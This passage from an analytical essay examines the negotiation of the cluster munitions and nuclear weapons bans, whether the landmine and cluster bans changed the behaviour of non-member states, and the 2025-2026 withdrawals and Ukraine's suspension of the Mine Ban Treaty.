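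| Each detects and engages a single target | Hitting whatever happens to be in the area |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Live explosives left on the ground |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out | Duds that stay dangerous because self-destruction failed |

Several allies had hoped that a self-destruct mechanism would be enough to exempt a submunition, and some owned versions of the M85, which had one. In Vienna, Norwegian researchers and a British bomb disposal expert presented test data and surveys from southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the M85 extensively, showing that self-destruction did not make it safe enough to exempt. Switzerland, France, Britain and the Netherlands also argued for exempting accurate and reliable weapons, citing the Red Cross. The Red Cross objected that it had described what was wrong with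 nearly all existing cluster munitions, not proposed a test for which ones states could keep.

MacKay then made each government defend its proposed exclusion in open meetings, with the Red Cross and campaigners present. Borrie writes that many participants saw most of the criteria as pretexts for keeping weapons that governments already had. As in the landmine campaign, the burden of proof had moved to the weapon's defenders.

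The compromise let Germany keep its SMArt 155 artillery shell, and France and Sweden their jointly made BONUS shell. This made the treaty easier for these producers to accept. The humanitarian harm was probably small, since each shell must carry fewer than ten submunitions and each submunition must look for a target. But the compromise also favours countries that can afford advanced weapons. The landmine coalition had refused a comparable American request to keep self-destructing mines.

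The producers still gave up weapons they had in service. Borrie (2009) reports in *Unacceptable Harm* that France withdrew its F.1 artillery shell in connection with signing the treaty. Each shell held 63 submunitions, and it failed the new test even though the submunitions had self-destruct mechanisms. The treaty gives members eight years to destroy their stocks, with possible extensions, but they may not use the weapons in the meantime.

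### Fighting alongside non-members

Article 1 forbids members to assist anyone in using cluster munitions. On its own, this could have exposed a Canadian officer to prosecution for helping to plan an operation in which American aircraft dropped them. American officials encouraged such worries. Two days into the Dublin conference, Stephen Mull of the State Department said the draft would even stop American warships from joining members in disaster relief, because most American units had cluster munitions in their inventory. Other NATO officials found this claim puzzling, but they wanted protection for joint operations.

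Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows members to take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons themselves, or expressly ask for their use when they alone choose the munition. A Dutch unit under fire could therefore call for American air support without breaking the treaty, even if the Americans chose to drop cluster bombs.

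In return, members must encourage non-members to join and make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using the weapons. The landmine treaty contains no such duty.

Britain also asked for a clause allowing members to "host" non-members that kept cluster munitions. It was legally responsible for American bases on its territory, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, and feared that weapons stored there would put it in breach. Many delegations saw the clause as a way around the ban, and the conference's Irish president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, dropped it. The final text does not mention hosting, and members have since disagreed about what hosting, if any, is allowed.

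Article 21 helped to bring in most of NATO, but it also let the United States go on using cluster munitions in joint operations without losing its allies' help, which removed one way of putting pressure on it. The Cluster Munition Coalition, the main campaign alliance, sharply criticised the article and tried to have it tightened on the last day of negotiations, but Canada refused. The campaigners' objection to the wording was reasonable, though a stricter article might have kept some allies out of the treaty and left fewer governments to press Washington.

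### Praise, status and the African vote

Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that praise did more than the shaming campaigners are known for in the early spread of both the landmine and the cluster munition bans. Governments joined because they wanted to be seen as leaders, and campaigners gave them credit for it. On this account, a norm cascade can start earlier than Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, and a norm can spread because great powers oppose it, not just despite their opposition.

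Petrova's *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development* argues that the norm in these two cases depended on support from developing countries in Africa and Latin America, which researchers usually portray as slow to adopt new norms. American opposition gave these countries a chance to show independence and raise their standing, and campaigners encouraged them to compete for leadership.

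The events in Dublin fit this well. Forty African states had already backed the process in a declaration at Livingstone, Zambia, on 1 April 2008. On 28 May, O'Ceallaigh presented a complete text and said it could not be changed. He was unsure whether the teetotallers would accept it, because it contained the exclusion for advanced weapons. Zambia's deputy foreign minister spoke first and was supportive, but did not endorse the text. Zambia then spoke again for the African group, accepted the text, and warned that the group would reconsider if anyone reopened it. New Zealand, Canada, Mexico, South Africa and others quickly followed.

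Most African states had few cluster munitions or none, so they could earn praise without giving up much. Britain had more at stake because it had used the weapons and kept large stocks of them. Its delegation fought hard to keep the M73, a rocket submunition fired from Apache helicopters, until 28 May, when the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would support a ban covering all the cluster munitions it had in service. Pressure at home contributed a good deal to this change. Campaigners had strong contacts in Parliament and the press, and as the conference opened, several retired British generals called for the strongest possible ban in a letter to *The Times*.

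By then, O'Ceallaigh's team knew there would be a treaty with or without Britain, but they believed that other American allies with stockpiles would find it harder to join if Britain stayed out. Developing countries supplied the majority that made the treaty possible, while Britain's decision affected how many countries with cluster munitions would join.

### The weaker protocol of 2011

States kept negotiating within the CCW after Dublin. At its review conference in November 2011, the United States and other major holders supported a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones could have stayed in use if they had a single safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism, and states could have delayed some of the restrictions for up to twelve years.

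American officials argued that the draft would reach the states outside the Oslo treaty, which they estimated held 85 to 90 percent of the world's stockpile. On the last day, fifty states declared the text unacceptable on humanitarian grounds, more than enough to block it under the CCW's consensus rule. Supporters of the Oslo treaty thus used a veto in the CCW, after having gone outside it to avoid vetoes.

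They were not obviously right. In the earlier ten-state example of forum-shifting, a strict rule for the willing states and a weak rule for everyone else did better than either rule alone. The 2011 protocol offered something close to that combination. It would have forced the major holders to give up millions of old munitions. No such protocol bound the United States when it began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

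The objectors replied that the protocol would legitimise the newer weapons. A government could have pointed to a recent treaty, negotiated at the UN, that allowed what the Oslo treaty banned. Pratt's finding that forum-shopping tends to reduce policy change supports them. Which argument is stronger depends on whether the stricter norm would restrain states that had not joined the Oslo treaty. If it would, the protocol might have weakened that norm for little gain. If not, the fifty states rejected the only limit that the largest holders were ready to accept.

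### A nuclear ban by majority vote

The campaign against nuclear weapons began in a similar way, with some of the same governments. Norway hosted a conference on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear explosions in Oslo in March 2013. Mexico held a second in February 2014, and Austria held a third that December, which 158 states attended. Delegates discussed burns, radiation, famine and why no relief agency would be able to respond, instead of the balance of forces between rivals.

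Two bodies that work by consensus had made little progress on disarmament. The Conference on Disarmament had not produced a treaty since the 1990s. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament in good faith. Its members review progress about every five years, but any of them can block the final document.

The coalition took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which voted on 23 December 2016 to open negotiations, by 113 to 35 with 13 abstentions. This gave the nuclear talks a formal UN mandate, which the landmine and cluster munition talks had lacked. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks, as did nearly all the allies that rely on American nuclear protection, including Norway. Norway had started the Oslo process and hosted the first humanitarian conference, but its government had since changed, and as a NATO member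 it voted against the mandate.

On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, after fifty ratifications.

The nuclear ban treaty has no equivalent of Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which lets members join military operations with states outside the convention. Members of the nuclear treaty may not assist or encourage any banned activity, or allow other states to station nuclear weapons on their territory. A clause protecting joint operations might have made the treaty easier for American allies to accept, but it would not have solved their main problem. Britain could fight alongside the United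 States without cluster munitions of its own, whereas Japan's security policy relies on an American threat to use nuclear weapons.

When the nuclear weapons ban treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed it, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia have not joined either. The parties make up nearly four in ten of the world's states, above the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest as a tipping point, but none of them would have to dismantle a weapon.

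### Whether the nuclear ban has had an effect

Supporters hope first of all that the treaty will stigmatize nuclear weapons. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* notes that nuclear weapons have now joined biological and chemical weapons, which were already illegal under their own treaties. In The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board*, Melissa Parke, who directs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, described the states that keep or endorse nuclear arsenals as a shrinking minority. But that minority is shrinking slowly, since the treaty reached 99 signatories and other members in September 2025, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025), and has gained only two since then.

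Most states in a region can also support a ban while those that have the weapons stay outside it. *The status of the TPNW* (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026) reports that 33 of 45 states in Asia are parties, signatories or other supporters of the treaty. The other 12 include China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, all of which are nuclear-armed.

Campaigners also want banks and pension funds to treat nuclear weapons as illegitimate, which may make it harder for the companies that build them to raise money. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in such companies, although the Dutch government had voted against the treaty. This is some evidence that a treaty can influence investors in a country that rejects it. The effect on weapons is probably small, because these companies depend mainly on government contracts.

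The long-term argument is that holdouts often join eventually. France and China, for example, joined the NPT only in 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect. But the NPT let both keep their weapons, so their example is weak evidence about whether a nuclear-armed state would join a treaty that required it to disarm.

Critics point out that the nuclear ban treaty has not eliminated any warheads. More than 12,000 remain, and the General Assembly's president expects the total to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026 without a successor. On the day the ban was adopted, the United States, Britain and France jointly declared that they would never join and would not accept any claim that it contributes to customary law. Under the persistent objector rule, a state that consistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming can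 avoid being bound by it, and these three objected before the treaty had any parties.

Opponents also say that the ban is divisive and could undermine the NPT, according to NTI. The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, but the ban is probably not the main cause. The first failure came in 2015, before negotiations on the ban had begun, and Russia blocked agreement at the second conference in 2022 over wording about its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. No state has left the NPT for the newer treaty. A weaker criticism is harder to dismiss: the ban gave frustrated governments another forum and left them with fewer reasons to compromise within the NPT.

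Meanwhile, the members have found work they can do without the nuclear powers. *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reported that they agreed at their review conference to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund. They also adopted a declaration on the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026). Aid could matter a great deal to people living near former test sites, even if the treaty never reduces an arsenal.

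### The three bans side by side

The coalition got a treaty adopted in all three campaigns, but fewer of the states that held the weapon joined when it mattered more to their security. Three cases are too few to isolate the cause, and the nuclear ban also offered allies fewer concessions and was negotiated when relations between the major powers were worse than in 1997. Still, Norway and the Netherlands had joined both earlier bans but refused the nuclear one, which suggests that their dependence on nuclear weapons mattered more than any dislike of the method.

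| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum left or bypassed | CCW | CCW | NPT reviews and the Conference on Disarmament |
| Voting rule | Two-thirds if consensus failed; no vote | Two-thirds if consensus failed; no vote | Majority vote for the mandate; text adopted by 122 to 1 |
| First move to agreed text | 11 months | 18 months | 4 years 4 months, including under 7 months from mandate to text |
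| First move to entry into force | 2 years 5 months | 3 years 8 months | 7 years 10 months |
| Producers and holders inside | 8 of the 12 biggest past producers and exporters signed | Britain, France and Germany joined; 85 to 90 percent of stocks outside, by the American estimate | None of the 9 nuclear-armed states |
| Importance to holders' security | Low for most, higher on tense borders | Moderate; other munitions could do much of the work | Very high; the basis of deterrence |

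## What the weapon bans changed in states that never joined

A coalition that negotiates without the United States, Russia and China is counting on its treaty to change their behaviour anyway. The landmine ban has the longest record for testing this. That record was encouraging until about 2014 but has got worse since, largely because of the war in Ukraine.

### How a ban can reach a non-party

The simplest way a ban can influence a state that never joined is through reputation. A government that uses or supplies a banned weapon can expect bad press and awkward meetings. In November 2024, mine survivors protested at the Mine Ban Treaty's review conference in Cambodia against an American decision to send mines to Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The effect depends on how much the government cares about its reputation.

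Allies can also apply pressure, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions requires its members to do so. When the United States announced in July 2023 that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine, Britain, Canada, Spain and New Zealand publicly stated their opposition to the weapons, but the shipments went ahead. Allies had more success with weapons on their own soil. After Norway and Britain joined the convention, the United States removed the cluster munitions it stored there, though it did not necessarily destroy them.

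A ban also shrinks the market. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. It told investors that the political climate had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. Investors can also push companies to stop production. Norway's state oil fund excluded ST Engineering, a Singaporean arms company, in 2002 for making antipersonnel mines, and in 2015 the company said that it no longer made mines or cluster munitions. Singapore has joined neither treaty and has not ruled out producing either weapon, so campaigners still list the country as a producer of both.

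The least obvious route is rhetorical entrapment, in which critics hold a state to the treaty language it has used. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig used the idea to explain why European Union governments that disliked admitting eastern European countries eventually did so. In his account, they were bound by decades of promising a united Europe. With a weapon ban, a government first endorses the aim, perhaps only to deflect criticism. Critics then quote its words whenever its conduct falls short. The government can admit the inconsistency, argue that its case is special, or change its policy. This works best in a country with a free press and a legislature that questions the government.

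### The landmine record up to 2014

In a 2015 study, Adam Bower asked whether a treaty made without the great powers could still change behaviour, including theirs. He compared what states did with antipersonnel mines before and after the ban, and examined how governments justified their actions. His figures run to 2014, and the last column of the table below updates them.

| Practice | Earlier level | Bower's figure, to 2014 | Latest figure |
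|---|---|---|---|
| Using mines | 15 states in 1998 | About two states a year | Five states in the 2026 Landmine Monitor |
| Producing mines | At least 50 states had done so | 12 kept the capacity | 12 non-parties on the 2025 list, four of them apparently active |
| Exporting mines | Some 34 states had done so | No confirmed transfers by states after 1997 | Two American transfers to Ukraine, announced in late 2024 |

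Mine use fell even though the world had not become more peaceful. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, counted 40 armed conflicts in 2014, the most since 1999. Governments therefore had many opportunities to lay mines, but very few were known to have done so.

The end of exports is harder to credit to the treaty, because confirmed transfers stopped in 1997, before it was in force. The United States had suspended its exports in 1992, in the same month that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines was launched, and other exporters followed. The campaign may have helped to end the trade, but legal obligation came too late to be the cause and at most helped to keep the trade from resuming.

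### What the monitors have found since

Nearly all these numbers come from Landmine Monitor and its sister report, Cluster Munition Monitor, which are published by the campaigns against the two weapons (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 2025). The reports fill a gap, because neither treaty has an inspectorate or requires non-parties to report. The campaigners have an interest in showing both that the bans work and that they are in danger, but they also criticise member states. For example, *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025) lists Greece and Ukraine as violating the landmine treaty because they missed deadlines for destroying their stockpiles that had passed more than fifteen years earlier.

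A bigger weakness is that researchers have less access to information about states that never joined. They can use official declarations to count the mines members have destroyed, but they must piece together Russian or North Korean practice from photographs, interviews and press reports. "No confirmed use" is therefore weaker evidence of non-use in a closed country than in an open one.

The five states in the latest landmine report are Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. About 30 other non-parties have no recorded new use, though most of them were not fighting the kind of war in which an army lays mines.

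Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that mines and other unexploded ordnance killed at least 1,955 people and injured 4,930 in 2025. Including a few people whose fate is unknown, there were 6,929 casualties, the most since 2020. This total is a poor measure of how governments behaved that year, because it includes casualties from old ordnance and from improvised mines laid by armed groups. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half to 1,602, largely because people were returning home after the fall of the Assad government.

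The casualty count for factory-made antipersonnel mines alone is more worrying for the ban. It reached 1,540 in 2024, three times the 2020 count and the highest since 2011.

Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Mines Action Canada reports that 42 members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed 1.49 million of those weapons, containing 179 million submunitions. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid agency, notes that members have no declared stocks left to destroy. These large reductions were all made by states that had joined the treaties.

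There is less evidence of change outside the member states. Ten countries used cluster munitions in the convention's first fifteen years, none of them members, according to UN News (2025). Five countries used them in 2025: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026) reports at least 1,063 casualties that year, most of them in Ukraine. That was the third-highest total since counting began in 2010 and, according to the mine clearance charity MAG (2026), nearly 240 percent more than in 2024. About 87 percent of the victims were civilians.

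Production of cluster munitions also tracks membership of the convention almost perfectly. Eighteen countries have stopped making them, and all except Argentina have joined. Another eighteen still make them or reserve the right to, and none of those is a member. The campaigners added Ukraine to this second group in 2026. Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that works with survivors, reports recent evidence of production in countries including China, India, Israel and North Korea. If the ban had a strong effect on production outside the convention, more non-members should have stopped, as Argentina did.

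The landmine ban did somewhat better on this test. Earlier editions of Landmine Monitor counted four countries that had stopped making antipersonnel mines without joining the treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States.

### Do treaties change states or sort them?

Members obey these bans and outsiders often do not, but the treaties may not have caused this difference. The governments that joined may have been the ones that had no use for the weapons.

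George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments mostly sign shallow treaties, meaning ones that change little of what states would have done without them. High compliance with these treaties is therefore unsurprising and tells us little about how states would behave under a demanding one. Deeper agreements need enforcement, they argued, because members have more reason to cheat on them.

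Jana von Stein tested a related idea in 2005, using an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade. Beth Simmons had found that governments that accepted the rule went on to restrict payments less often. Von Stein modelled the decision to accept the rule together with later compliance, and concluded that much of the apparent effect came from differences between states that existed before they accepted it. In von Stein's terms, the agreement screened states more than it constrained them. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched states that had accepted the rule with similar states that had not, and still found an effect. Selection can therefore explain part of a treaty's record without explaining all of it.

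Bower argues that many members of the landmine treaty did give something up. Most of the states that had produced mines, including several of the largest exporters, abandoned the capacity to make them. And 24 states joined during armed conflicts, when mines should have been most useful to them. If the treaty had attracted only states with nothing to lose, these states should have stayed out.

This refutes the crude version of the objection but not the more careful one. Most of the former producers no longer expected to need mines at home. Some governments at war may have joined to get help clearing mines, or may have expected to break the rule quietly. Angola signed in December 1997, used mines again when its civil war resumed, and ratified only in 2002, after the fighting ended.

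Bower's reply is also about members. Selection should work the opposite way for non-members, because the states that stay out should be those that most want the weapon. Any restraint they show is therefore harder to dismiss. But the fall from 15 users to about two counts members and non-members together, so it does not show how much non-members held back.

A fair test of the treaty's effect on non-parties would include only those fighting wars in which antipersonnel mines would have been useful. The data would need to start well before 1997, to account for trends already under way. The test would also need to compare antipersonnel mines with a weapon that has similar uses but that the treaty does not ban, most obviously antivehicle mines.

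Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten non-parties were at war in the early 1990s and ten in the early 2010s. The number laying antipersonnel mines fell from eight to three, while the number laying antivehicle mines fell from eight to six. Changes in warfare would probably explain a fall of about two for both types. The remaining fall of three for antipersonnel mines would be a rough estimate of the ban's effect, assuming that nothing else made those mines less attractive. The estimate would still be shaky because it compares so few wars.

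### The United States and landmines

American policy is the closest available test of entrapment, because the United States endorsed the goal of eliminating antipersonnel mines before it refused to sign the treaty in 1997, mainly because of Korea. It has changed its policy repeatedly since then.

| Year | Decision | Compared with the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress suspends exports | Closer |
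| 1998 | Clinton aims to join by 2006 if the military finds alternatives | Closer |
| 2004 | Bush drops that aim, but will end the use of mines that do not self-destruct after 2010 | Mixed |
| 2014 | Obama ends production and purchases, and rules out use outside Korea | Closer |
| 2020 | Trump lets commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere | Further away |
| 2022 | Biden restores the limit to Korea | Closer |
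| 2024 | Biden approves two transfers to Ukraine | Further away |
| 2025 | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an end to Biden's limits | Further away |

Up to 2014, US conduct looks much as Bower would predict. The United States never joined the treaty, but it came to behave much like a member. It made its last antipersonnel mines in 1997, and its forces had not used them since the Gulf War of 1991, except for a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Obama administration officials described their policy as a step towards joining.

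The 2003 invasion of Iraq allows a rough comparison, because states had by then banned antipersonnel mines but not yet cluster munitions. American forces had antipersonnel mines available in the region and used none, but they used cluster munitions on a large scale. The ban is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that an army advancing quickly on Baghdad had good reason to bomb the troops ahead of it but little reason to lay minefields that might slow it down.

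A sceptic would say that the United States gave up mines in the wars where it did not need them and kept them in Korea, where it thought it did. This explanation fits the record at least as well as entrapment does. But entrapment better explains why successive administrations kept returning to the treaty's wording and adopting parts of it when they could have ignored it.

Ukraine was a harder test of the norm. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the two transfers of antipersonnel mines that Biden approved in November and December 2024 seemed to reverse the 1992 export suspension. Ukraine was also a member of the treaty and had promised never to acquire such mines. The administration still defended the transfers in humanitarian terms, saying that the mines would become inactive after a short time and that Ukraine had promised not to use them in populated areas. So the norm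 affected how the United States defended the transfers, and perhaps the conditions it attached, but did not prevent them.

Hegseth's order shows how easily an administration can undo this kind of restraint. The *Washington Post* reported in December 2025 that his memo called for a new policy without geographic limits and described the mines as a "force multiplier", a military argument that uses little of the treaty's language. The order did not by itself put mines in the ground, and the 2026 Landmine Monitor did not find new use by the United States. But official US policy has moved away from the ban, and no treaty obligation prevents this.

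### The United States and cluster munitions

The pattern was similar for cluster munitions, but the restraint was weaker. In the summer of 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference agreed on the ban, the Pentagon announced that from the end of 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. The timing suggests the Oslo process influenced the decision. The Pentagon was also defending an alternative to the ban, since the rule would have let it keep any weapon that met the standard. In November 2017, it cancelled the deadline because it did not have enough replacements.

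American law also restricted exports of cluster munitions that failed more than 1 percent of the time. Biden used a waiver to send older artillery shells to Ukraine in July 2023, and officials again offered reassurances about failure rates and where Ukraine would fire the shells. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least seven transfers announced by the United States by October 2024. Neither Ukraine nor the United States had joined the convention, so both were legally free to do this.

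The trade has since begun to recover. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). There was no evidence of new American production, but there were signs that it was planned. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. Textron's exit in 2016 may have closed the last American production line for a time, but demand for the weapons continued.

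The last confirmed American use of cluster munitions was in Yemen in 2009. *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (Carey, 2026) reported unverified allegations that Israel, the United States or both had used them in Iran in 2026. If the United States did use them, it ended a pause of more than sixteen years, which was the best evidence of American restraint with this weapon.

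### Russia's use of both weapons

Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in February 2022. It has also fired cluster munitions, including both old stocks and newly developed models. North Korean cluster munitions appeared in Ukraine in 2025, although Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) could not establish whether Russian or North Korean troops had fired them.

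All the routes of influence were weak in Russia's case. The European governments most likely to object had already imposed heavy sanctions over the invasion, so using a banned weapon added little to the penalties Russia faced. Russian arms factories do not depend on Norwegian or Dutch investors. North Korea, another non-party, could supply what Russia lacked. People who might have quoted Russian officials' own words against them faced prosecution for criticising the war.

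In July 2023, after more than a year of documented Russian use, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had not used cluster munitions in Ukraine and reserved the right to do so if Ukraine used them first. Although this denial protected nobody, it is the one faint sign of stigma, because a leader who saw nothing wrong with the weapon would have had no reason to deny using it.

Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions ban, so it uses those weapons as a non-member, like Russia, but it did join the landmine ban, so its reported use of mines is a question of compliance. Russia's use of both weapons helped lead to Ukraine's. Once one side in a war uses a weapon freely, the other has a military reason to do the same and an argument that critics will find hard to answer. The same reasoning applied to the American transfers to Ukraine in 2023 and 2024.

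### Which effects on outsiders hold up

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) maintains that stigma against cluster munitions has influenced states' behaviour. This is well supported if it means that some governments outside the bans have felt obliged to justify themselves. American officials did so under four presidents, often by promising limits that they had no legal duty to accept. The long halt in confirmed landmine exports, which included countries that never joined the treaty, is also well documented. The campaign deserves more credit than the treaty for starting the halt, which lasted until a major exporter wanted to supply mines to a friendly state.

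The evidence on companies is good but narrow. Textron and ST Engineering stopped making cluster munitions, plausibly in part because they had lost sales or investors. This pressure seems to work on firms that sell abroad or raise money on open markets. State-owned factories in Russia and North Korea do little of either.

Whether the bans reduced the use of either weapon by states that never joined is much less certain. The landmine ban plausibly had an effect before 2014, since few governments used mines in a period with many wars. The case is weaker for cluster munitions, because both users and producers remain concentrated outside the convention. China's restraint is almost no evidence either way, because although China is listed as a producer of both weapons, it has not fought a major war since 1979.

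Evidence of lasting change is weakest in wars that a government believes it could lose, which is where change would matter most. Russia ignored both bans in such a war. The United States, which was not fighting, set aside its own limits to supply Ukraine. There is also no clear case of a non-party with a large arsenal giving up either weapon for good while it still saw a serious military need for it.

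## Why member states left the bans

Five states left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and the end of February 2026, the first ever to do so. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine. Ukraine, also a member, says it has suspended the treaty. Russia's conduct led these members to pull back from the treaty, although the ban's founders had hoped that members would gradually change how outsiders behaved.

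### How a state leaves

Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty gives every member the right to withdraw. A withdrawing state must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. But if the state is fighting an armed conflict when the six months run out, it remains a member until the conflict ends. Article 20 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions has the same terms.

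The conflict rule stops a government from dropping the ban just when it most wants the weapon, but it also gives the members most exposed to attack a reason to leave in peacetime. If Estonia had waited until Russian troops crossed its border, it could not legally have laid a mine until the war was over. The emergency exit that the United States requested in 1997 would have removed this reason to leave early, but it would also have let any member under attack use mines again.

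### Five exits

The United Nations published the five governments' notices in 2025, each under the country's name: *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland*.

| State | Ratified or acceded | Gave notice | Left | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's war threatens its neighbours, so Estonia needs the widest choice of defences |
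| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Alternatives cannot replace antipersonnel mines |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines would slow an invasion, and membership did not protect Ukraine from them |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Finland must be ready for a long, large-scale war |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | An enemy could exploit Poland's restraint |

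Most of these governments acted together. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Their parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities. Lithuania's voted 107 to 0 with three abstentions (Babel, *Lithuania to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*), and Latvia's voted 66 to 14 (The Baltic Times, 2025, *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*). Poland's lower house voted 413 to 15, according to the Ukrainian outlet prm.ua.

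Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It gave notice in September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Its government had argued that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine and that Lithuania should not rule out a means of defence. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country was considering the same step.

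The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals. Lebanon joined while five states left, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports 162 members in November 2026.

Rearmament has moved more slowly than the withdrawals. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) cites a July 2025 Reuters report that Lithuania and Finland would start making mines in 2026, for themselves and for Ukraine. Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* (2026) reported that Poland was still consulting manufacturers in July 2026, and that one of them, BELMA, wanted to make millions of mines. In late November, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) still described mass production in Poland and Finland as a plan.

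### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the mine ban treaty under Article 20 because it was at war. In July 2025, 299 deputies in its parliament voted instead to suspend the treaty until Russia's aggression ends (Bereziuk, *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention on the Prohibition of Anti-Personnel*). The one-sentence official notice, which the UN published as *Ukraine* (2025), cites the Vienna Convention without naming an article, but the law itself relies on Article 62 of that convention (Human Rights Watch, *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025).

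Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw from a treaty or suspend it after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically alters what the treaty still requires of them. Russia's full-scale invasion drastically changed Ukraine's circumstances from 2005, when it ratified the Mine Ban Treaty. But members of that treaty promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", and Article 20 prevents a withdrawal from taking effect during an armed conflict, so they foresaw that a member might be at war. A right to suspend would also make Article 20 pointless, because a state that could not withdraw in wartime could suspend the treaty instead.

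Russia's use of mines does not give Ukraine a legal way out of the treaty either. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium*, a legal analysis, explains that Ukraine cannot treat Russia's mine use as a breach because Russia is not a party. Even if Russia had joined, the law of treaties does not let a state respond to a breach by setting aside humanitarian protections for people.

Other members have said the same. Switzerland objected in October 2025 that the treaty allows withdrawal but not suspension, according to Counter-IED Report's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine’s suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, New Zealand and Colombia among the other states that objected. That December, the members' annual meeting concluded that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and that Ukraine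 must keep to the treaty's terms.

The meeting had no court or penalties to enforce this. A year later, Ukraine still said the treaty was suspended for the duration of the war, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United Nations reported that campaigners had found signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, so some of the mine use probably began before the suspension.

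### The case for leaving

Poland made the governments' argument most directly, writing in its notice that hostile states might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Ukraine's foreign ministry likewise said that Russia had gained an asymmetric advantage by using mines on a large scale, according to Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*. The Ukrainian politician Roman Kostenko said in United24 Media's *Ukraine Moves to Exit Anti-Personnel Landmine Ban Treaty*, "We cannot remain constrained by agreements that our adversary ignores."

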